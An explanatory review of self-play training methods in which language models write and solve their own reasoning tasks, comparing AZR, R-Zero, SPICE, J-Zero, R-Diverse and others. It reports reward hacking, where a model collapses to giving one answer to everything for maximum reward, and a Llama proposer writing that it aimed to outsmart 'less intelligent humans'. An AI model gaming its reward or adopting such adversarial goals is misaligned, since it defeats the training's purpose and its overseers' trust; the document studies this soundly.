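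Llama gained the least from AZR, which raised its overall score by 3.2 points. Training the same model on human-curated mathematics problems raised it by 4.5 points.

### How much does training the proposer add?

If AZR depends mainly on a learned curriculum, the model should do much worse when it isn't trained to write better tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested this and several other changes on the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model.

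| Version | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No training for the proposer | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Untrained model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |

When the proposer wasn't trained, the model still gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for full AZR. Showing the proposer earlier tasks and using all three types of question each mattered more than training the proposer. Variety among the tasks may therefore contribute more than precise control of their difficulty.

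The version without proposer training removes the reward for writing suitable tasks, but the tasks could still change. The proposer and solver share their parameters, so training the solver also affects what the proposer writes.

*CompassPlay* repeats the comparison with the 7-billion-parameter coding model. Full AZR averaged 56.9% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when only the solver was trained. In mathematics, full AZR scored 47.7% and the solver-only version scored 48.0%. Zhao and colleagues had instead found most of the benefit in mathematics. The starting models and benchmarks differ, and the solver-only version in *CompassPlay* was run only once, compared with three times for full AZR. Still, the two experiments suggest that the difficulty reward has a small and unreliable effect.

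That small effect also takes a lot of compute. The solver-only run in *CompassPlay* used almost as many GPU-hours as full AZR (70 against 71) because it kept measuring the difficulty of every task. These measurements account for most of the 44% of step time spent on the proposer's reward. Without a proposer to reward, the trainer could skip them, and the solver could train for many more steps in the same time. Neither paper tests whether those extra steps would make up for the missing reward.

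Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, found something similar with supervised training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs in Lua, and an interpreter supplied the correct outputs. The model then trained on the programs whose output it had predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. After three rounds, with the latest model writing the new programs each time, accuracy on a fresh test rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. A model trained once on the same number of programs, all written by the original model, reached 14.6%, so most of the gain came from having more programs with correct outputs. Schröder calls the remaining 2.1-point difference inconclusive, which leaves it unclear whether having an improved model write the programs helped.

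### Is a hard task a useful one?

AZR gives the same reward to all tasks with the same pass rate. These tasks may not be equally valuable, because Bay and Yearick's analysis of GRPO shows that two tasks at the same pass rate can push a model's parameters in different directions. A program can also be hard to trace merely because it is long and convoluted.

*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty reward with one based on the direction of parameter changes. For each task that the solver sometimes solves, the method computes the parameter change that would make the correct answer more likely. It compares this with the change that would make the correct solutions to 32 mathematics problems more likely. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.

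After 200 steps, this reward beat AZR's by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, but it used about a third more computation. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, the leads were 1.0 and 0.7 points, which could arise by chance with three runs.

*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the proposer targets, 146 programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter coding model still failed to solve after ordinary RLVR. The proposer writes an easier version of one of these problems, then a harder version of the easier one. This raised pass@20 (the chance that at least one of 20 answers is correct) by 2.5% over AZR on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

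Both improvements depend on problems from outside the loop. Jana and colleagues use real contest problems, and *CompassPlay* uses mathematics problems with worked solutions. A small set of human-written problems seems to help steer the proposer, even when the solver never trains on them directly.

### Variants that did not help

Zhao and colleagues also published a list of ideas that they tried and dropped:

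| Change to AZR | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the solver to predict which error a program will raise | No noticeable change, at a higher computing cost |
| Make the proposer build programs out of earlier ones | No significant difference |
| Start the buffers with LeetCode programming problems | Better coding scores at first, but the same plateau and lower mathematics scores |
| Choose recent tasks more often as examples | Signs of collapse |
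| Reward complex programs | No clear benefit |
| Reward programs or answers that differ from earlier ones | No significant difference |
| Remove comments from programs | Significantly worse performance |
| Remove global variables | Noticeably worse performance |

Building programs out of earlier ones was meant to create an automatic curriculum, with each generation more complex than the last. But the proposer often wrote a program that just returned the result of an earlier one, which made the new task no harder. The reward scheme didn't specifically penalize this shortcut.

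The result for comments is more surprising, because comments can explain what a program does and so make the question easier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comments act as hints, letting the solver succeed at tasks that would otherwise be impossible. If so, a task's difficulty in AZR depends partly on how much help the proposer writes into it. Global variables sometimes gave away the answer, yet removing them also hurt performance, possibly because the trainer removed them after the proposer had finished, so the proposer was rewarded for a slightly different program from the one it wrote.

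### What an independent analysis found

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) ran AZR on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models and studied how they changed.

**The tasks became harder.** The researchers collected 800 deduction questions from different points in training. The trained 7-billion-parameter model and its untrained starting point answered each question eight times. Later questions had lower pass rates and drew longer answers. Because the same two models answered every question, the change must come from the questions, not the solver's progress. The trained model also adjusted its answer length to the difficulty more than the untrained one did. However, pass rates can't show whether the later questions required better reasoning or just more steps.

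**The model's output became less varied.** Chae and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Entropy fell during training for both model sizes, but stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role. A 3-billion-parameter version whose proposer received no updates lost less entropy. The researchers think this is because the standard version updates the shared parameters for both roles, which doubles the pressure on them.

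**Targeting a 50% pass rate didn't help AZR.** One experiment replaced AZR's reward with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the share of correct attempts. This reward is highest when half of the attempts succeed, and R-Zero, another self-generated curriculum, uses the same target. The change lowered AZR's final validation accuracy by 2%. That is small enough to be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that a proposer should aim for a 50% pass rate. The reason for that target is that the training signal is largest at 50%, but AZR's original reward already favors tasks in a range where the signal is fairly strong. At a pass rate of 26%, the large-group formula for GRPO gives 88% of the maximum signal.

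**The untrained models caught up when they had many attempts.** On the programming benchmarks MBPP+ and HumanEval+ and on AIME, AZR's models had higher pass@k than the untrained models when k was small. When k was large, the untrained models scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. AZR therefore made correct answers more frequent, but these tests provide no evidence that it enabled the models to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

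Chae and colleagues add a mathematical argument for such a limit. AZR reinforces only answers that the model samples, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so this strict version of the argument rules out very little. A second version bounds how much one update can raise the probability of very unlikely answers, but small increases compound over many updates. A rise of 2% per step would multiply a probability by about 20,000 over 500 steps.

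**Training left 45.7% of the 7-billion-parameter model's parameters unchanged.** That share was lower than in publicly available models trained with ordinary RLVR and higher than in those trained on worked solutions. The models also differed in their data and training settings, so self-play may not be the cause of these differences.

Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer is the critical component for improvement. Their experiments show that it writes harder tasks over time, but not that the harder tasks cause the solver's improvement. Zhao and colleagues' solver-only version performed only slightly worse, which suggests that the proposer's reward, at least, is not critical.

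### What does "zero data" leave out?

"Zero data" means that people supplied no questions or answers for the reinforcement learning, apart from the seed program. AZR still relies on a great deal of human work, since its starting models had already learned from huge amounts of text and code. That preparation matters, because the coding model began with a lower mathematics score than the general-purpose model and finished with a higher one.

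People also designed the three types of question, the validity checks and the executor's role. They wrote detailed prompts asking the proposer for programs that require many steps of reasoning and keep track of changing values, and suggesting trees, graphs, recursion and dynamic programming. In writing these prompts, they made some of the choices a curriculum designer would make.

The prompts may also help explain what Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". At step 132, while planning a new task, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that it wanted a ludicrously convoluted function and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The proposer is told to write a difficult puzzle for a "test subject" and gets a higher reward when the solver usually fails, so the wording may be an exaggerated version of that assignment rather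 than a sign of a lasting goal. Zhao and colleagues report several such passages from Llama but don't say how common they were. They conclude that a system that writes its own tasks still needs human oversight, but acknowledge that they did not work out how to provide it safely.

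## What happens when no program can check the answers?

A Python executor can mark answers about programs, but most questions have no such check. One substitute is a vote: the model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built a self-generated curriculum on this idea. Mathematics scores rose for three rounds of training, but the voted answers became less accurate each round, and in a fourth round the scores fell too. Later methods use documents, human examples, hints or a trained judge to keep the improvement going.

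### How R-Zero writes and labels its questions

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model. One copy becomes the proposer (the paper calls it the Challenger) and the other becomes the solver. Each round has three phases:

1. The proposer trains for 5 steps with GRPO. It writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one 10 times, and the proposer's reward depends on how much those answers agree.
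2. The proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one 10 times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The trainer keeps a question only if 3 to 7 of the 10 answers match it.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps with GRPO on the remaining questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

R-Zero's proposer reward uses the same formula, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, as the 50%-target reward that Chae and colleagues tried in AZR. In R-Zero, though, s is the share of answers that match the most common one, not the share that are correct. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch, and the reward can't fall below 0. Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with the lower bound from Bae and colleagues, but that bound is about whether answers are correct rather than whether they agree with each other.

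The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. In the second row, the solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer.

| Stage | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | OctoThinker 3B | OctoThinker 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 | 36.4 |
| Untrained proposer | 44.4 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 28.2 | 38.2 |
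| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 29.3 | 38.5 |

The two Qwen models made over three-quarters of their total gain in the first round. In that round, training the proposer added 3.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.5 points for the larger one and less than a point for the OctoThinker models.

The reported gains outside mathematics are less certain. R-Zero's project page shows the smaller Qwen model rising from 37.4% to 51.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. But *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 51.6% before R-Zero training and 54.2% after it. Much of the original gain may therefore come from a prompt or answer format that the model handled badly before training.

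R-Zero performed nearly as well as ordinary training on human-labelled problems. With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero averaged 49.9 across the seven mathematics scores in the paper's comparison, while GRPO with human labels averaged 50.6. Running R-Zero before training on the human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone.

### Why the vote becomes less reliable

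The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's answers split evenly, which is also when a vote is most likely to pick the wrong answer. Suppose the solver always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. The table shows what happens with ten independent attempts if a coin toss settles ties.

| True pass rate | Average reward for the proposer | Chance that the pseudo-label is right |
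|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 10% |

Pass rates of 0.7 and 0.3 receive the same reward because they produce the same amount of agreement, even though the pseudo-label is usually right at 0.7 and usually wrong at 0.3.

Huang and colleagues argue that their filter also improves the labels, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. That is a good reason for the lower limit of three matching answers. But the upper limit of seven makes the labels worse, because it removes the questions with the most reliable votes. In the example, at a pass rate of 0.7, the pseudo-label is right 90% of the time before filtering and 84% of the time after it.

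A vote works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If half of the attempts are right and the rest are spread over many mistakes, the right answer nearly always wins. Mathematics questions often have many possible wrong answers, which may be why most of R-Zero's early labels are correct. But nothing checks that a question has an answer. A question with missing information can split the solver's answers and earn the proposer a high reward.

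Like any grading error, a wrong pseudo-label can make GRPO train against correct reasoning. R-Zero samples five rollouts per question when it trains the solver. If three of them match a wrong label and two give the right answer, GRPO assigns each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22.

Huang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy on 200 questions from each round, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. Accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also became harder. The solver from the end of the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's.

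A second analysis used Gemini's answers as the reference and found lower accuracy. The table gives its results for the 4-billion-parameter model and for a version in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Label accuracy, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Label accuracy, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
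| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

GPT-4o and Gemini make mistakes too, probably more often on harder questions, so the true decline could be smaller. Still, the 16-point fall is well outside the sampling error of about 4.5 points, and accuracy fell every round against both references. The single model had less accurate labels from the start, and its score peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

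The researchers doubt that wrong labels are the main reason scores eventually drop. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked when its labels were 70.6% accurate, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its labels were 48.8% accurate. They therefore suggest that training only on self-written data may also reduce variety or amplify a model's biases.

This comparison doesn't rule out wrong labels as the main cause. The scores fell in the round after each peak, when the labels were 53.4% accurate for the smaller model and 42.2% for the larger one. That is a much narrower gap, and larger models may tolerate more errors. A direct test would be to replace the pseudo-labels with reference answers and keep the questions the same.

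### When agreement becomes the goal

Voting can fail even when people write the questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on existing problems without using the known answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. Unlike R-Zero, this method took a new vote at every training step.

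At first, the model improved about as quickly as one trained with the true answers. But on the 17,398 problems from *DAPO*, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with true answers kept improving. The reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem.

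This collapse is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. The objective rewards the model for agreeing with itself and has no term for correctness, so a model that always answers 7 earns the maximum reward on every problem.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled validation set made from 1% of the problems was enough to find a good stopping point.
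- **Fixing the labels.** Votes from the untrained model, collected once before training, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented reward hacking for three full passes. Choosing that third by how strongly the votes agreed also worked, so this remedy doesn't need true answers.

R-Zero has some protection against this kind of collapse. It fixes its pseudo-labels for a whole round, and its filter removes any question on which more than seven answers agree, so a solver that gave every question the same answer would have nothing left to train on. But the filter also removes the high-agreement questions that kept training stable in the third remedy.

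### Taking the answers from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, replaces the vote with an answer from a document. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question and an answer based on it, while the solver sees only the question.

Suppose a passage gives the half-life of iodine-131 as eight days. The proposer could ask what fraction of a sample remains after 24 days and store 1/8 as the answer. The solver has to remember the half-life and do the calculation. If it always makes the same mistake, a vote among its answers would mark the mistake as correct, but comparing them with the stored answer would reveal the error.

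The solver answers each question eight times. If p is the share of answers that match the stored one, the proposer's reward is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)²/0.02).

This reward peaks at 1 when p = 0.5. It is still 0.82 at p = 0.25, where R-Zero's formula gives 0.5, so SPICE penalizes questions less for missing the 50% target. An invalid question earns −0.1.

The corpus has 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. Average scores rose from 35.8 to 44.9 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 43.0 to 48.7 for the 8-billion-parameter one. OctoThinker models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. SPICE also beat a version in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, so a proposer that adapts to the solver helped more than a stronger fixed one.

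Both the proposer and the solver changed during training. The solver from step 200 correctly answered 55% of the questions written by the step-200 proposer, but only 35% of those written by the latest proposer. Later solvers raised the share of the step-200 proposer's questions answered correctly from 55% to 85%.

The documents provide outside facts, but the model can still misread a passage, copy an error or write a question that makes no sense without the text. If the solver reliably answers correctly, its answers will rarely match a wrong stored answer, and the question will earn almost no reward. A wrong stored answer is more likely to go unnoticed when the solver is less reliable.

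SPICE's multiple-choice questions create another problem because the solver can guess among four options. If it guesses evenly, p is 0.25 on average and the proposer's expected reward is about 0.68, compared with about 0.91 for a question with a true pass rate of 50%. The proposer can therefore get about three-quarters of that reward by asking about an obscure detail that the solver can only guess. SPICE prompts the proposer to write questions that the solver can answer without the document, but doesn't check this when computing the reward.

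SPICE also needs someone to select suitable documents. *WIST* removes this requirement by searching the open web for material in a chosen subject, and it typically did better than training on a prepared corpus.

### Adding human examples

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's vote but adds human-written questions and answers. The proposer receives zero to five of these examples, chosen at random, each time it writes a question. The solver also trains on the human examples, which are weighted more heavily than the generated questions. A filter selects questions of medium difficulty from both sources.

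The "few" in the name refers to the examples in each prompt. The whole pool contains about 2,300 or 11,600 examples, which is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on five mathematics and four general benchmarks. They took the results for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

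| Method | Outside material | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python executor | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, R-Few slightly beat General-Reasoner at 8 billion parameters but trailed it by 3.6 points at 4 billion. More than half of R-Few's 3-point lead over R-Zero at 8 billion comes from two small tests, AMC and GPQA-Diamond, so the exact size of that lead is uncertain.

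When the proposer was not trained, R-Few's average with the larger model fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 on the general tests. Removing the difficulty filter lowered the averages to 69.1 and 38.1. No experiment separated the two uses of the human examples, so the improvement over R-Zero could come from better questions, training the solver on correct answers, or both.

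R-Few still uses votes to label the generated questions. Human examples may lead the proposer to write clearer questions, but they can't correct a mistake that most of the solver's answers share. Yu and colleagues don't report how accurate the pseudo-labels were. Examples from one subject tended to help most in that subject. A trainer can therefore choose examples to target particular subjects, but with a narrow set the model could improve less in others.

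### Learning from hints

Open-ended tasks such as writing an email have no single correct answer, so neither a vote nor a stored answer works well. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints instead. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers once with the hint and once without it. Training then makes the hinted answer more likely and the unhinted one less likely, even when the model sees only the question.

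The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the model's view of its own unhinted answer. For an answer a with T tokens, a question q and a hint h, it is

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | q, a₍<ₜ₎) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₍<ₜ₎)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the hint and −1.2 with it, δ is 0.3. The hint has made each token of the original answer about 26% less likely on average. The proposer loses some reward for long hints and repeated questions.

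δ is meant to be large when a question is hard and the hint supplies something the model lacked. But a hint to answer in French would also produce a large δ without making the answer better. *G-Zero* trains only on pairs in the lower half of the δ values, which would probably exclude such an extreme case but could still include a hint that only changed the tone.

A theorem in the paper bounds how far the best model from training can fall short of the ideal one, assuming a simplified reward and enough variety in the questions. The bound grows with the number of pairs in which the hinted answer is not actually better, so the theorem can't show that hints improve answers.

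G-Zero uses no outside documents, examples or judge, so it has little protection against hints that are persuasive but wrong. The paper reports gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and 5.21 points on AIME 2025. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) later tested G-Zero and found similar gains on AlpacaEval, 3.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 5.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.9 points.

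### Training a judge alongside the solver

Chu and colleagues' method, J-Zero, uses a judge that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. This score is the solver's reward, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's average score is low. The solver trains on the questions whose answers received the most varied scores.

A fixed judge eventually stops being useful, because it can't tell good answers from slightly better ones. J-Zero therefore trains the judge too, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

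- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver trains to answer questions.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should beat the solver's answer to the whole task at once.

If the judge gives the answer labeled better a raw score d points higher than the other answer's, the predicted probability that it is better is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Training raises this probability. The labels don't come from the judge's own scores, so its existing biases can't directly determine them.

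Chu and colleagues checked the pairs with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, Claude rated the solver's answer above the proposer's in 87.9% of cases, but rated the assembled answer higher in only 21.1% of its comparisons. If both kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the judge's first training labels agreed with Claude's ratings. The assembled answers won more than half of their comparisons from the fourth round on, and later won 70–80%. The solver's win rate against the proposer fell to about 66%.

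The table shows average scores on tests with checkable answers and on open-ended tests.

| Method | Checkable, 4B | Open-ended, 4B | Checkable, 8B | Open-ended, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 15.5 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 53.1 | 15.3 |
| J-Zero, fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | not tested | not tested |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 58.6 | 23.4 |

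With the smaller model, J-Zero improved for all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The version with a fixed judge performed similarly to J-Zero for about three rounds and then leveled off, which is good evidence that updating the judge prolongs the improvement.

But J-Zero achieved about 82% of its improvement on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended ones with a fixed judge, without those updates. This judge was an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a large set of preferences. J-Zero's "zero data" label therefore leaves out the most important outside information in the system.

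Chu and colleagues also found that removing the assembled answers from the judge's training hurt the final results, even though those pairs were unreliable early on. Adding them only from the fourth round might work better, but the paper doesn't test this.

A trained judge can still reward the wrong things. Assembled answers may be longer and look more thorough, so the judge could learn to reward length over quality. Language models also judge the three open-ended benchmarks, and they may have some of the same biases. Human ratings would show how much of the gain comes from better answers.

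## Why do self-written tasks lose variety?

A proposer that earns its reward only for difficulty has little reason to explore. Once one type of question reliably splits the solver's answers, the easiest way to keep scoring is to write it again with new details. The solver then trains on near-copies, like these:

- A farm has 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 legs in total. How many are rabbits?
- A car park holds 35 cars and motorcycles with 94 wheels in total. How many are cars?
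- A club sells 35 tickets, some for $2 and some for $4, and takes $94. How many cost $4?

All three reduce to the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, and the answer is always 12. A solver that has learned to do one gains little from the others.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) lists five questions from an R-Zero run that all ask for the smallest n for which one polynomial divides another. Two are the same question, and another has no answer because x² + x + 1 never divides xⁿ + 1.

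### What R-Zero's repetition penalty misses

R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by shared wording and reduces each question's reward in proportion to the size of its group. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this penalty doesn't compare questions with those from earlier rounds, so the proposer can keep returning to old themes without being penalized. The penalty also compares only wording, so the chickens, cars and tickets would probably count as different questions.

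The team had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Those levels are probably too high, because the instructions told GPT-4o to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates. Some of the rise is automatic, since matches are easier to find as the store of old questions grows. With R-Diverse, the share fell from 59% to 53% even though its store was growing too.

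### How R-Diverse works

R-Diverse adds two parts to R-Zero. Skill-Aware Measurement (SAM) compares the methods that questions require:

1. A 7-billion-parameter coding model turns each question into a short Python function that solves it, with the numbers as inputs and neutral variable names. The three questions above should become nearly the same function.
2. An embedding model turns the function into a vector, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
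3. The penalty within each batch uses this similarity instead of shared wording.

The Memory-Augmented Penalty (MAP) extends the comparison to earlier rounds:

1. After each round, the trainer stores the questions on which 30–80% of the solver's answers agreed.
2. Each new question loses reward if it is too similar to the closest stored question, or to the store as a whole.
3. Stored questions make up 30% of the solver's training set, which helps it remember earlier skills.

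If m is the similarity to the closest stored question and a is the average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

0.5 · max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, a − 0.25).

With m = 0.9 and a = 0.45, the penalty is 0.3. The difficulty reward in this version can't exceed 0.5, so even a question of ideal difficulty would lose more than half its reward.

The code is only a rough proxy for skill. For example, two unrelated counting problems could both become a loop that tries every possibility. The coding model is also larger than the smaller of the two solvers, so R-Diverse relies on outside help that R-Zero doesn't have.

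The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse, 4B | 42.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse, 8B | 49.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

R-Zero's score fell from 49.1 in round 3 to 42.9 in round 5 with the smaller model, and from 54.7 to 53.1 with the larger one. After three rounds each, R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger one. Among the other baselines, Absolute Zero scored 46.4 with the smaller model and 52.7 with the larger one. Socratic-Zero, which gets its questions from an outside model, scored 56.1 with the larger model, almost level with R-Diverse.

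The steady rise is also less certain than it looks. In round 4, the smaller model's score on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, rose from 6.3 to 16.0, while its average on the other six benchmarks fell by half a point.

Li, He and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using the smaller model:

| Version | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.6 |
| No MAP | 49.6 |
| MAP without its similarity penalties | 49.9 |
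| MAP without old questions in the solver's training | 51.2 |
| No SAM | 50.5 |
| SAM without the translation into code | 50.8 |

The similarity penalties mattered most, which supports the team's explanation. But replaying old questions added 1.4 points without introducing new kinds of question, so some of R-Diverse's advantage comes from less forgetting.

### Steering the proposer toward neglected topics

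Mishra's method, Prism, uses an embedding model to place problems from the MATH training set in a space where similar problems lie close together. A clustering algorithm then divides them into 128 groups. Prism assigns each new question to the nearest group and keeps a running count, across rounds, of how many of the proposer's questions fall in each group.

The proposer's reward is

g · (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄)),

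where n is the count for the question's group and n̄ is the average count. The factor g depends on difficulty. It is 1 when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and 0 when fewer than 50% or more than 90% do. At 75% agreement, a question earns 6 in a completely neglected group, about 2.8 in an average one and close to 1 in a very crowded one. An unsuitable question earns nothing, however rare its topic. Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer.

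| Proposer | Groups used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% |
| Prism | 107 | 42% |

R-Zero's training worsened coverage. One group held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average per group. Prism's coverage is wider partly by definition, as Mishra acknowledges, because the reward and the coverage measurement use the same map.

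With a 4-billion-parameter model, Prism beat R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 points. Mishra describes the R-Zero results as a new run under the same conditions, but five of the seven scores match those in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places. The R-Zero scores may have come from an earlier paper, which would make the comparison less controlled than it seems.

Prism's score also varied with the weight of its rarity bonus. On 500 MATH problems, it scored 78.3%, 79.8%, 81.0% and 78.8% with weights of 1, 3, 5 and 8, while R-Zero scored 79.6%. All of these differences could be noise. Prism also aims for 75% agreement and R-Zero for 50%, so Prism's pseudo-labels are probably more accurate, which could explain some of its lead.

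### Does DARC tackle the same fault?

*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) proposes training the proposer first and the solver afterwards. This is mainly meant to fix wrong pseudo-labels and a target that shifts as the solver changes, rather than the loss of variety. Suppose a question is slightly too hard for the solver, so the proposer learns to write easier ones. If the solver then improves enough to find that question too easy, the proposer should have learned to write harder ones instead. When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver they tested.

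DARC's proposer receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%. Its reward depends on how close a fixed solver's success rate is to the target. Once trained, the proposer writes a set of questions, and the solver works through them from easy to hard. The pseudo-labels come from votes by a copy of the solver that can read the documents.

Nothing in this reward discourages repetition, and Fan and colleagues don't report how varied the questions are. The 20,000 documents probably add variety anyway, and a proposer's questions can't become less varied once it has stopped training.

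DARC raised average scores on nine benchmarks from 41.9 to 52.2 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.9 to 56.3 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Fan and colleagues also reran SPICE, the earlier document-based method, and got 50.2 and 53.9. The SPICE team had reported 51.4 and 55.4, which would reduce DARC's lead to less than a point.

### Does more variety cause better scores?

R-Diverse and Prism each change several things at once, so the effect of variety can't be isolated from their scores. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test, using an R-Zero loop in which the proposer could not use a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary. The blocked words changed with every batch, so the proposer couldn't settle on a fixed template. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and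 three runs.

| Vocabulary blocked | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Blocking 25% made the questions more varied at both sizes, but it helped only the larger model. Variety is therefore not enough if the restriction makes it hard for the proposer to write good questions. It also isn't always necessary, since two methods that limit the proposer's loss of entropy raised the larger model's score by about 2 points while the measured features of its questions changed by less than 2%.

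The team then tested the questions outside the loop by training new 4-billion-parameter models on them. They used the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. The model trained on the more varied set scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero questions. Wrong labels can't easily explain this gap, but the number of questions might, because in a separate check the varied run had produced about twice as many correct ones (325 against 163). A stricter test would use sets of equal size and difficulty, with several training runs for each.

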